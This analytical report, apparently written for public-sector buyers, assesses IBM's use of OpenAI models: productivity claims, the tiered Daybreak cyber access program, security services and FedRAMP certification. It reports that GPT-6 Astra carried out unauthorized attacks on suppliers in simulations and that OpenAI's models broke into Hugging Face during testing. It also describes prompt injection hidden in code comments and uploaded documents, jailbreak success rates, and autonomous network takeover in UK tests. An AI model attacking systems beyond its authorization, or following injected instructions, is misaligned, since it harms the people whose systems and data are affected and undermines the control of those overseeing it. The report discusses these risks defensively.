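IBM's most repeated claim for the platform is that it makes consultants up to 50% more productive. The figure comes from the January 2024 launch, where IBM credited it to "early adopter teams" on a single client pilot that involved designing, building and testing applications. The pilot predates every OpenAI model in the partnership. IBM didn't disclose the number of people, the measure of productivity or the basis for comparison, and "up to" implies that most teams gained less. Two years later, IBM repeated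 the figure alongside a count of more than 150 client projects without mentioning the pilot, which made the gain appear to apply much more widely.

The second big claim is that IBM saved $4.5 billion in its own operations, but IBM has described that figure in different ways. Krishna told investors that IBM had ended 2025 with $4.5 billion in "annual run-rate savings", meaning the amount it would save in a year at the pace it had reached by then. IBM's *Productivity with AI and innovation* presents the same sum as gains made over three years. Krishna's version is probably right, because it is more precise and executives have legal reasons to be careful about what they tell investors.

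It is harder to tell how much of the saving came from AI. Ali's March article attributes it to an effort to embed AI across IBM, while the case study attributes it to a combination of AI, hybrid cloud, automation and consulting. According to Futurum, cheaper IT infrastructure accounted for more than $600 million and AI-powered customer support for about $191 million a year. Even if the $4.5 billion includes both, they make up less than a fifth of it, and the infrastructure saving may have little to do with AI agents.

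Some of the detailed results are weaker than they first appear. Futurum reports that IBM's AskHR agent resolved 94% of 16 million annual inquiries without a person, but IBM's case study limits the 94% to "common inquiries" and traces the project back to 2016, well before ChatGPT. Futurum also reports that IBM's IT help desk cut calls and chats by 74% in a year, but IBM measures the same 74% from the tool's launch in 2023. In finance, the case study's 90% cut in processing time was a projection.

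IBM's pre-tax profit margin rose by one percentage point in 2025, and its consulting margin rose by 1.8 points. Ali argues that rising profits show the platform works, and this is stronger evidence than the 50% claim because the accounts cover the whole business. But prices and job cuts also affect margins, and a higher margin for IBM doesn't mean clients pay less. Ali gave one example of a client that may have benefited, a European drug company for which IBM was the cheapest bidder, ahead of low-cost offshore firms.

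The other figures have similar weaknesses. More than 20,000 IBM employees reported average productivity gains of 45% with Bob, but these are their own estimates. IBM advertises cost reductions of 50–60% from Enterprise Advantage, citing its own internal data. The results at Providence are more concrete, such as internal transfers that go through 12 days faster, but that project used IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, so it isn't evidence about OpenAI's models. IBM's Consulting Advantage page also features Arizona's child safety department, which used AI to process documents and help caseworkers, but the page gives no measurements.

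### Trials in public bodies

OpenAI's examples from government involve narrow tasks, including literature reviews at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (the US public health agency) and work on tax documents in Georgia. The hours saved on such tasks mean little without an error rate, because the harm from a missed study or a misread tax form can outweigh the time saved.

Government trials have covered a wider range of office work. Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT to 175 employees in 14 agencies. The state reported in 2025 that, by their own estimates, the employees saved an average of 95 minutes on the days they used it, or about a fifth of a working day.

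The UK's Government Digital Service ran a much larger trial in the last three months of 2024. About 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that ran on OpenAI's models and was built into programs such as Word and Excel. Their savings, also self-reported, averaged 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of their working time. The gap between 26 and 95 minutes may be due more to who took part and how each government asked the question than to the software.

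In January 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions published a study of Copilot. The department surveyed roughly 1,700 staff who had the assistant and 2,500 who didn't, adjusted for differences between the two groups, and estimated the saving at 19 minutes a day. The comparison group makes this estimate more credible than the other two, though it still relies on what staff said about their own time.

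The UK's Department for Business and Trade went further in its 2025 evaluation of a pilot with 1,000 Copilot licenses by also observing people doing set tasks. Those with Copilot summarized reports faster and better than those without it. They made slides faster but worse, and were slower and less accurate at analyzing data in Excel. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. This is the most useful of the four evaluations for a buyer because it shows that an assistant can save time on average and still make some work worse.

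People can also misjudge their own speed. In 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI, ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tools made them 19% slower, but they believed they had been 20% faster. This is a reason to distrust the 45% gain IBM's staff reported with Bob and the minutes civil servants reported saving with ChatGPT and Copilot.

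All these trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and the government trials tested assistants that mostly answered questions or drafted text. GPT-5.6 and its successors are far more capable, and an agent that completes a whole task could save much more time than a chatbot. The old percentages are therefore a poor forecast of what an agency would gain from IBM's platform today. IBM and OpenAI could produce a better forecast by measuring time and errors on the same cases with and without the agents.

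## How the joint security services find and fix software flaws

IBM launched a joint security service with OpenAI on 22 June 2026, when it joined OpenAI's Daybreak program, seven weeks before the companies announced their wider partnership. The service uses OpenAI's models to look for vulnerabilities in a client's software. A vulnerability is a mistake that lets an attacker do something the software's owner never allowed, such as reading other people's records. Daybreak's rules determine which models IBM can use for this work.

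### OpenAI's levels of access

Defenders and attackers often need the same help from a model. An engineer might ask for proof that a flaw in her own payroll system is dangerous, and a criminal who has found that system online might ask for the same proof. The request alone isn't a reliable way to distinguish them, so OpenAI vets customers and relaxes the model's restrictions for those it approves. OpenAI called this vetting system Trusted Access for Cyber when Daybreak began.

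Restrictions that treat everyone as a possible attacker also get in the way of legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes many defenders running into high refusal rates from all the leading models. OpenAI's early answer was GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model adapted for security work, which TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists among the parts of Daybreak at its launch in June. In August OpenAI split approved access into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI now applies them as follows:

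| Level | Who can have it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra | Specialized cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organizations | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

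The "trusted" access level, Blue, only slightly increases how often a model complies with advanced requests. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports results for a set of these requests, most of which would be alarming from a stranger. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them under standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0% under Red. Blue removes the outer filters that screen security questions, which helps with reviewing code or investigating a break-in. The model itself still declines the riskiest requests, so OpenAI had to train a separate model to handle them.

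OpenAI restricts access to its newest models further because of what they can do. It rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity, its top level, if the model can do either of two things without human help: find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of this level. OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached it, and in September Fortune (2026) reported that only a small group of testers, including the US government, had access to the model's full cyber abilities. Both GPT-6.2 models are rated Critical, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

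The grading works only if the restrictions at the lower levels resist misuse and only approved users can get into approved accounts. OpenAI reports that the public version of Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. About one attempt in twelve still succeeded against Astra. For approved users, OpenAI checks identities, monitors use, and since September has required individuals to log in with a hardware key, a small physical device that a thief can't copy remotely. Companies approved for GPT-6 Cyber must also connect from network addresses they have registered.

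An approved customer can't pass its access on to clients, so IBM serves them through Daybreak's partner program. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two forms of partnership. A partner can build the models into a product with limited functions, or its own trained staff can operate the models and give the client the results. IBM describes its offering as a managed service, so it probably takes the second form, in which the client never uses the cyber model directly. The same page features security products from 16 other companies, including Cisco, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, so IBM has plenty of competition.

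A government body with its own security team can also apply to Daybreak directly, through a separate form. A purchase, discounted or not, doesn't guarantee approval.

### IBM's application security service, step by step

The invented revenue department from the sales example might run a website where taxpayers can see their bills. The department would want to know whether one taxpayer could open another's bill.

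IBM starts by connecting software it calls a "security harness" to the department's code. The harness runs on IBM Consulting Advantage, passes code to OpenAI's models and collects their findings. It has read-only access, so the models can examine the code but can't change it. This protects the department from harmful edits, whether a model makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it. For example, an attacker could hide instructions in a code comment, a trick called prompt injection, and a model with permission to edit might follow them and add a flaw.

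Read-only access can still expose the code. IBM says the harness runs inside the client's environment, but the model presumably runs on servers belonging to OpenAI or a cloud company, in which case some of the code has to leave. Ordinary Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps no copy of what it processes. IBM may have negotiated better terms. The department should ask, because code often contains passwords that programmers forgot to remove.

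The next limit is what IBM calls "bounded execution". An agent may need to run the program to check whether a suspected flaw is real. IBM doesn't specify the bounds, but they normally mean using an isolated copy of the system and restricting which tools the agent can use and which machines it can reach. This keeps a test from crashing the live website or spreading to the tax database.

Tests of OpenAI's models give good reason to enforce such limits from outside the model. In September, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In July, OpenAI's models broke into a real company, Hugging Face, during testing. OpenAI tells Daybreak customers to keep security work away from production systems and the open internet, and to test those boundaries regularly.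 It has also urged them to turn on a feature that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen.

Within those bounds, the models rank the parts of the code by how likely they are to contain a serious flaw. The login page and the code that retrieves a bill would probably rank near the top, and the page listing office opening hours near the bottom. Ranking controls cost, since a large organization may have millions of lines of code and OpenAI charges for every token the model reads. But a flaw in a low-ranked part can go unseen, so a clean result means little unless IBM also states how much of the code the models examined closely.

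The models then validate each suspected flaw by gathering evidence that it exists and that someone could exploit it. In the department's case, this evidence would show whether the suspicious code exposes other people's bills or whether a check elsewhere in the program prevents it.

IBM's announcement ends there, without mentioning the report that the client receives or the repair. A good report would show how to reproduce the problem and explain what an attacker could gain from it, and the department's programmers would need both pieces of information to write a fix. They can't leave the fix to the service, because it has read-only access. They could write it themselves, pay IBM's consultants to do it, or use Codex with OpenAI's Daybreak add-on, which prepares fixes for a person to review. Whoever makes the fix then has to check that the flaw is gone and that taxpayers can still see their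 own bills.

IBM suggests that clients begin with a few important applications and later move to continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring makes sense because every change to a program can introduce a new flaw.

### Why validation matters

Most code scanner alerts are false alarms. Suppose a department's scan produces 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are real flaws and 950 are false alarms, and a validation step then keeps 90% of the real flaws and rejects 95% of the false alarms. That leaves 45 real flaws and about 48 false alarms, so the share of alerts that are real rises from 5% to about 49%.

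If a programmer needs an hour to look into each alert, the original list takes 1,000 hours, or 20 hours for every real flaw. The shorter list takes about 93 hours, or about two for every real flaw. The check discards five real flaws, but the time saved usually justifies this. A team with only 100 hours could review the whole shorter list and find 45 flaws, compared with about five if it picked 100 alerts at random from the original list.

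These results depend on the quality of the check and on how many flaws there were to begin with:

| Case, starting from 1,000 alerts | Real flaws left | False alarms left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check, 50 real | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Keeps 90% of real, rejects 95% of false | 45 | About 48 | 49% |
| Keeps all real, rejects 95% of false | 50 | About 48 | 51% |
| Keeps 90% of real, rejects 99% of false | 45 | About 10 | 83% |
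| Keeps 90% of real, rejects 95% of false, but only 5 real | 4 or 5 | About 50 | 8% |

Rejecting more false alarms shortens the list far more than catching the last few real flaws does, because false alarms are much more common. The last row shows the risk for organizations with well-maintained software. The same check that worked well on poor code produces a list that is more than 90% false alarms on good code, and programmers who get a list like that may stop reading it.

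IBM advertises greater "speed, and precision" but hasn't published the share of flaws the service finds or the share of its alerts that are false alarms. An agency could measure both during a pilot by having an independent engineer add known flaws to a copy of its code and counting how many the service finds. Checking a sample of the other alerts by hand would show what share are false alarms.

### Project Lightwell

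IBM's application security service looks at code the client owns. Much of an organization's software consists of open source components, which anyone may read and reuse. Red Hat, IBM's open source software business, says these components make up as much as 90% of companies' code. The people who maintain a component may be volunteers with no connection to the thousands of organizations that depend on it.

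IBM and Red Hat announced Project Lightwell in May 2026 to find and fix flaws in these components. Red Hat described it as a $5 billion commitment backed by more than 20,000 engineers. That is about $250,000 per engineer, perhaps a year's pay for a well-qualified one, so the engineers are probably not all new full-time staff.

The project centers on a clearinghouse where, according to Techzine, a company can confidentially report a flaw in a component it uses. IBM and Red Hat test a fix with the help of AI, then send the company a version that is ready for use. They also offer the fix to the component's maintainers so that other users can benefit.

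Lightwell often backports a fix, which means applying it to the older version of a component that the client already runs. Without backporting, a department that needs one small repair may have to install a much newer version, which could break other programs and require months of testing. Many organizations put off updates for that reason and remain exposed to the flaws those updates would fix.

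Lightwell went on sale in July with more than 6,500 repaired components, about a tenth of the more than 62,000 open source packages that IBM alone uses, according to Techzine. Red Hat expects the catalog to grow into the millions. The confidential clearinghouse was open only to financial companies at launch. Government and other industries were due to follow, but no date was given.

OpenAI's part in Lightwell is hard to isolate. IBM said in June that the project would use OpenAI's cyber capabilities "alongside other frontier AI models" to review and repair code. In its July announcement, Red Hat credited a mix of AI models and human engineers and did not mention OpenAI. StorageReview's *IBM and Red Hat Launch $5B Project Lightwell, Join Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* reports that the two companies joined Glasswing, a similar security program run by Anthropic, nine days before they announced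 Lightwell. Lightwell could probably continue without OpenAI, which is reassuring for clients but makes its results weak evidence of how well OpenAI's models perform.

### IBM Autonomous Security

IBM and OpenAI plan to combine OpenAI's models with IBM Autonomous Security, which deals with attacks on running systems. Its agents might work out which alerts belong to the same break-in, block a stolen account, or disconnect an infected computer. OpenAI's models would most naturally help with the investigation, since incident response is one of the uses OpenAI lists for Daybreak Blue.

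Mistakes do more harm here than in code scanning. A false alarm about a piece of code wastes an hour of a programmer's time, but an agent that wrongly disconnects a benefits server on payment day causes the same disruption an attacker could. Some of OpenAI's other partners leave the final step to people. Proofpoint's agent recommends actions that a person controls, and Zscaler's repairs need human approval. An agency considering IBM's service should ask for a list of the actions the service can take without human approval. In IBM's security investigations, people still spend far longer checking the agents' work than the agents spend doing it.

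### Flaws the models have found

The best evidence that OpenAI's models can find serious flaws comes from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Experts had already searched V8, but OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown vulnerabilities in it that an attacker could combine. OpenAI's researchers confirmed them and told Google, which issued a fix.

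OpenAI also claims to have found at least five vulnerabilities in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database, and more than 400 in the core of a popular operating system. It hasn't named these products because the fixes aren't finished. Withholding the names is normal and responsible, but outsiders can't yet check these claims as they can the ones about Chrome.

Patch the Planet, a Daybreak project with the security firm Trail of Bits, brings the models to open source maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the project found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in its first week. The team submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 written reports, and many more findings were still going through confidential disclosure. Dozens of the firm's engineers cleared their schedules to take part, so the totals reflect a large human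 effort as well as the model. Some of the bugs may not affect security.

One maintainer said their project had paid for a security audit the year before and that many people had since run AI tools on its code. Patch the Planet still found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, and the maintainer told Trail of Bits that the reports were better than any others the project had received that year. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so this may be one of the best results, but finding nine flaws in recently checked code is still a strong result.

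In OpenAI's own test of finding flaws and writing them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber, the most permissive model, scored below the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the lower score to Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports. IBM hasn't said which model its service uses, and access to a cyber model wouldn't necessarily give a client better findings.

Newer general models have improved quickly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are a rough guide at best, but Astra's gains are large at all three levels.

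### The UK tests of December 2026

On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took control of the network's most protected part without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in this one. It gave the models a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The five hours in the headline was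 its fastest run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions.
- The network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice the attack and respond.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login details.
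- Some built-in Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked fixes issued from September onward.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most organizations' networks. These differences could help or hinder an attacker, since a bigger network has more ways in but is harder to navigate.

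The missing security team probably matters most, because alert defenders would have a long time to spot a model that needs 15 hours. The extra access means the tests are better evidence of what a model can do once it has a foothold than of whether it can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in its next version. But it regards the current results as a minimum, since better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. Its conclusion that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating seems right.

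For IBM's clients, the tests are indirect evidence, because they measured attack and IBM sells defense. GPT-5.6, which IBM named in August, failed on a network that its successors broke into every time, so IBM's service could be much stronger or weaker than a buyer expects, depending on which model it runs. At $168 a run, using the model to test a similar network every month would cost about $2,000 a year, far less than the client would pay for the people who supervise the tests and fix what they find.

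### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers can use the same abilities. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders because defenders can't yet use it as freely. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June without any comparable rise in attacks. But on 24 November, Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September.

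OpenAI's vetting can't stop attackers who never apply for access. The NCSC found that many were using cheap open models, which anyone can download, or illegal resellers of commercial ones. AISI estimated this summer that leading open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open model with GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities would arrive between March and June 2027. Graded access therefore gives defenders a few months' head start, which helps only if they use it to fix flaws.

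Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Techzine's article on Patch the Planet reported that open source maintainers were already struggling with large numbers of AI-generated fixes, most of them useless. Better models replace some of these with reports of real flaws, which are worse for maintainers in one respect because they can't be ignored. Once a maintainer publishes a fix, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong, which puts every user who hasn't installed it at greater risk than before.

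OpenAI accepts much of this, conceding in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that "discovery alone does not protect users". It has security engineers review the findings first and help write the fixes, so that maintainers receive fewer and better reports. Lightwell applies a similar idea with more people and money. Some evidence suggests that a well-supported project can keep up. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said in November that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. He also said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, although *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that he expected attacks to rise sharply too.

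Defenders have a lasting advantage with their own code because they can search it for flaws before they release it, and no attacker can exploit a flaw they have removed. A small open source project or a government department with two programmers may not have the staff to benefit from this, however good the model is.

The attacks seen so far also suggest that finding new flaws isn't the most urgent job for most organizations. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting with AI were new. An agency that is months behind on installing existing fixes would gain more from catching up than from a longer list of flaws. Lightwell's backported repairs could help it catch up. IBM's application security service makes more sense for an agency that already installs fixes promptly and has programmers free to act on what the models find.

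## Which OpenAI products a US agency may use, and for what data

A federal agency that wants to use OpenAI's models first has to decide how much harm would follow if its data leaked, changed without permission or became unavailable. It then needs a version approved for data that sensitive. OpenAI's own government versions of ChatGPT and the API are approved up to Moderate, the middle of three levels. For more sensitive data, an agency can use the models through Amazon's government cloud, which offers fewer of them.

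### What FedRAMP does and doesn't approve

FedRAMP assesses a cloud service's security, and its levels describe the damage a security failure could do. FedRAMP's *Important Considerations*, an older guide that the program keeps for reference, defines them as follows:

- Low means limited damage to an agency's work, its assets or individuals.
- Moderate means serious damage, such as financial loss or harm to a person short of death or physical injury. Nearly 80% of certified services are at this level.
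- High means severe or catastrophic damage. Police, emergency, financial and health systems often hold data of this kind.

All three levels are for unclassified data. The agency has the final say on which one applies, because the same kind of information can be more dangerous to expose in one context than in another. A home address might be Moderate in a grant application but could well be High if it belongs to a protected witness.

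FedRAMP changed its terms in July 2026. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that Low, Moderate and High became Classes B, C and D, with a new Class A for companies that plan to achieve a higher class later. FedRAMP also calls its approval a "certification" instead of an "authorization". According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, too many people thought an authorization was "a blanket risk acceptance" for the whole federal government. OpenAI and IBM still mostly use the old terms.

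An agency has to authorize its own system even if every cloud service in it is certified. One of its officials looks at who can log in, what data they can enter and what the system does with the results, then formally accepts the remaining risk. The official can use FedRAMP's security review rather than inspect OpenAI's security from scratch.

Certification is also weak evidence that a model gives good answers. The levels concern keeping data confidential, unaltered and available, and a model can meet all three requirements and still misread a disability claim.

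### How OpenAI got its certification

OpenAI used FedRAMP 20x, a faster process that the government announced in March 2025. Under the older process, a company writes a long description of its security controls. Under 20x, it must provide measurements of how well its protections work, which FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* tells companies to collect continuously. For example, a company that might once have submitted a policy requiring staff to log in with two forms of identification could now supply an automatic count of the accounts that use them.

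The main benefit is that the evidence stays current. A written description can be accurate on the day of an audit but wrong a month later because someone changed a setting. Some processes depend on people and can't be checked automatically, and the pilot rules required companies to recheck those at least every three months. The rules let either an independent assessor or FedRAMP examine a company's evidence. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement who examined its evidence.

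The weakness of 20x is that companies choose much of what they measure. FedRAMP calls its guidance on this "intentionally vague" and usually sets no target numbers. It expects companies to compete on the quality of their evidence, but this works only if agencies read that evidence. A small agency without a security engineer may just check that the certificate exists.

In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to AI chat services for everyday use by federal workers if at least five major agencies wanted them or the council of federal chief information officers recommended them. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list, and OpenAI planned to reach the Low level by early November. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and the API had reached the Moderate level.

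The FedRAMP Marketplace, the public list of certified services, has what appears to be OpenAI's entry, with a certification date of 9 January 2026. That was probably the approval at the Low level. FedRAMP counts one agency letter authorizing use of the service. The count is surprisingly low for a product that a whole federal department uses, perhaps because agencies are slow to send in their letters.

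### OpenAI's products by level

OpenAI lists four products on its government page. The list covers the FedRAMP levels and Impact Level 5 (IL5), a US defense level for sensitive unclassified data, including national security system data.

| Product | Low | Moderate | High | IL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT FedRAMP (the government version of ChatGPT Enterprise) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI API FedRAMP | Yes | Yes | No | No |
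| API on AWS GovCloud | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Codex on AWS GovCloud | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AWS GovCloud is the part of Amazon's cloud that the company keeps separate for government and regulated customers. OpenAI couldn't have used 20x to take its own service to High, because 20x wasn't yet open at that level. As of July, FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot Class D in late 2026 and offer it formally in early 2027. The older process remains open to new applicants until June 2027.

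Through AWS, agencies can use OpenAI models with more sensitive data, but they have fewer models to choose from. AWS made GPT-5.4 available in GovCloud on 3 June (AWS, 2026). Three weeks later it announced High and IL5 approval (*OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Bedrock is the AWS service that offers models from several companies. AWS added GPT-5.6 on 24 August, but *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) does not include Sol, the flagship model. An agency with High data may therefore have to use a weaker model than an agency with Moderate data. It should also confirm that the June approval covers models AWS added later.

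OpenAI also offers ChatGPT Gov, which an agency hosts itself using OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI recommends it for sensitive work but leaves it out of the table, so an agency would have to determine the level of its own Azure setup.

FedRAMP covers federal agencies, and states set their own rules. Texas runs a similar program called TX-RAMP, and OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists both of OpenAI's FedRAMP products at TX-RAMP Level 2. The hypothetical state revenue department from the earlier examples would need to check its own state's requirements.

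### What the government versions leave out

The government versions lack some features of the commercial ones. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, updated in late November, lists the current limits.

In a web browser, government users get only chat mode, so they can't hand a long task to an agent. In July, OpenAI described work mode on the web as "coming soon", but it still isn't available, and the November page no longer lists it as coming. The desktop program has chat, work and Codex modes, along with automations and built-in plug-ins, if the agency installs it with special government settings.

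Web search is "offline", meaning it searches pages OpenAI has already stored. A caseworker who asks about a regulation that changed yesterday could get the old text with no obvious sign that it is out of date. OpenAI advises users to upload the current document when timing matters.

Software that uses the API has to send its requests to a separate government address. OpenAI supports seven types of request there, which cover getting answers from a model, continuing a conversation, handling files, listing the available models and screening text for harmful content. The list doesn't include embeddings, which turn text into numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. Many programs that search large document collections depend on them, so a developer moving such a program to the government API would need a different search tool.

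Government customers can use all the flagship models and Daybreak security models that OpenAI offers through its commercial API. Specialized models for images, speech and life sciences aren't available to them yet.

A federal agency could use the OpenAI products that IBM plans to embed as follows:

| What IBM is embedding | For Moderate data | For High or IL5 data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | Flagship models through the government API | GPT-5.4 on GovCloud, and GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna if the approval covers them |
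| Codex | Desktop program or command line, with government settings | GovCloud version |
| ChatGPT Work | Work mode in the desktop program only | None listed |

ChatGPT Work has the biggest gap. IBM wants to use it to redesign office processes, but OpenAI lists no version for High data. For Moderate data, an agency has to install software on each user's computer. IBM could fill some of the gap by building its own agent on the API.

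OpenAI also warns that announcements about its commercial products don't necessarily apply to the FedRAMP versions. So when IBM says it will embed OpenAI's products in its platform, IBM may not mean the versions that agencies are allowed to use.

### IBM's own authorizations

In April 2026, IBM (2026) announced FedRAMP authorization for 11 of its software products, all on AWS GovCloud. They include watsonx.ai, which gives access to IBM's Granite models and others such as Llama, and watsonx Orchestrate, which coordinates AI agents. FedRAMP's *National Archives and Records Administration* page lists IBM Automation Services for Government, so at least one agency has authorized part of this range.

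IBM Consulting Advantage wasn't among the 11, and IBM's *Federal government solutions* page doesn't list it either, even though IBM announced its authorization on GovCloud in May. A search found no Marketplace entry that confirms the authorization or gives its level. An entry could still cover the platform, because IBM groups its certified products under broad names.

Even if IBM described the authorization accurately, it predates the August agreement. The assessment presumably didn't cover OpenAI's models as part of the platform, because IBM hadn't yet announced that it would add them. The simplest solution would be for IBM to route its requests to the approved OpenAI models on GovCloud, but it hasn't said whether it will.

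How much this matters depends on what the consultants put into the platform. If they use it to write code from a general description, and the finished tool runs on the agency's own systems, the platform may never hold federal data. If they load real case files, the agency needs to know the platform's level and which models can read those files. Internal procedures and source code fall between these two cases. IBM already markets the platform to federal agencies for planning moves to the cloud, which could involve detailed information about their systems. Before giving consultants any of this material, an agency should ask IBM for the platform's Marketplace entry and a list of the models the entry covers.

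### A request from caseworker to model and back

Take an invented federal agency that compensates farmers for storm damage. It has rated its claims data Moderate. IBM builds a tool to help caseworkers check claims, and the tool runs in the agency's account on a certified cloud service. OpenAI itself names case management tools as a use for its API. A request might go like this:

1. A caseworker signs in with her agency account and opens a claim. The tool checks that she is allowed to see it.
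2. The tool collects the claim form, the inspector's report and the relevant rule. It leaves out the farmer's bank details, which the model doesn't need.
3. The tool sends the text to OpenAI's government address with the agency's access key, and asks for a list of missing evidence and a draft letter.
4. The model asks for last year's claim as well. It has no direct access to the database, so the tool checks the caseworker's permissions and then sends the document.
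5. OpenAI's service returns the list and the draft. The tool logs the exchange, and the caseworker corrects the letter before sending it to the farmer.

At step 3, a programmer might test the tool with a commercial key and OpenAI's commercial address. If nobody changes them before real claims go in, the tool will appear to work, but the data will go to a service outside the certification. The agency can prevent this by blocking the commercial address on its network. Mismatched settings don't carry the same risk, because OpenAI rejects a government key at the commercial address with an error, and likewise rejects a commercial key at the government address.

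The agency also has to decide what OpenAI keeps. OpenAI says it doesn't train its models on this data, but some API methods store uploaded files and earlier conversations. If IBM uses them, copies of claims will exist outside the agency's database, and the agency's rules on keeping and deleting records have to cover those copies too.

OpenAI's certification covers its own service, and the cloud company's covers the servers that run IBM's tool. IBM's code has no certification of its own in this example, so the agency has to examine it, including the permission checks at steps 1 and 4, before authorizing the system. Those checks matter if a farmer attaches a document with hidden text that tells the model to fetch other people's claims. OpenAI's certification wouldn't stop this attack, but a tool that refuses to release documents from unrelated claims would, even if the model followed the hidden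 instructions.

### When the data are more sensitive

If a second agency wanted the same tool for emergency medical requests after a storm, it would probably rate the data High, because an altered or missing record could lead to deaths. IBM could not then use OpenAI's own API for that agency.

IBM would have to send the requests to OpenAI's models on AWS GovCloud instead. AWS says customers' data stay within GovCloud and that it never uses them to train models. The database, the logs and any search service that handles the records would also need approval at High. FedRAMP's older guide lists reliance on outside services with a lower level among the common obstacles to certification. For example, a tool that kept its records at High but sent error reports containing patients' names to a Moderate service would not protect those names at the required level.

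The model might change from Sol to Terra, and IBM would then have to rerun its test cases, because a prompt that reliably produces a complete list of missing documents with one model may not do so with another. Staff would also have to stop copying records into the ChatGPT desktop program, because it is approved only up to Moderate.

For a defense office, the tool would need approval under the Pentagon's own rules. OpenAI's models on GovCloud have IL5 approval, but as with FedRAMP, the approval covers only one part of the finished system. IL5 doesn't allow classified data.

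Which OpenAI product an agency can use depends on the agency as well as the type of data. "Controlled unclassified information" is the government's term for records that aren't secret but still need protection. Kelley reports that FedRAMP Moderate covers such information, so a civilian agency could use it with ChatGPT Enterprise. But a defense official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) said that within the Pentagon this information "cannot be on a commercial model". For that reason, the Pentagon had OpenAI's product set up in a separate environment.

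### Which agencies have access

An OpenAI spokesperson told Kelley that GPT-5.6 reached federal customers on 10 July, one day after its public release. Existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers, including those in the OneGov discount program, didn't have to buy anything new. By late July, all staff at the Department of Health and Human Services had access to several GPT-5.6 models, including Sol. That access doesn't necessarily extend to using the models with every record the department holds, because health systems often contain High data.

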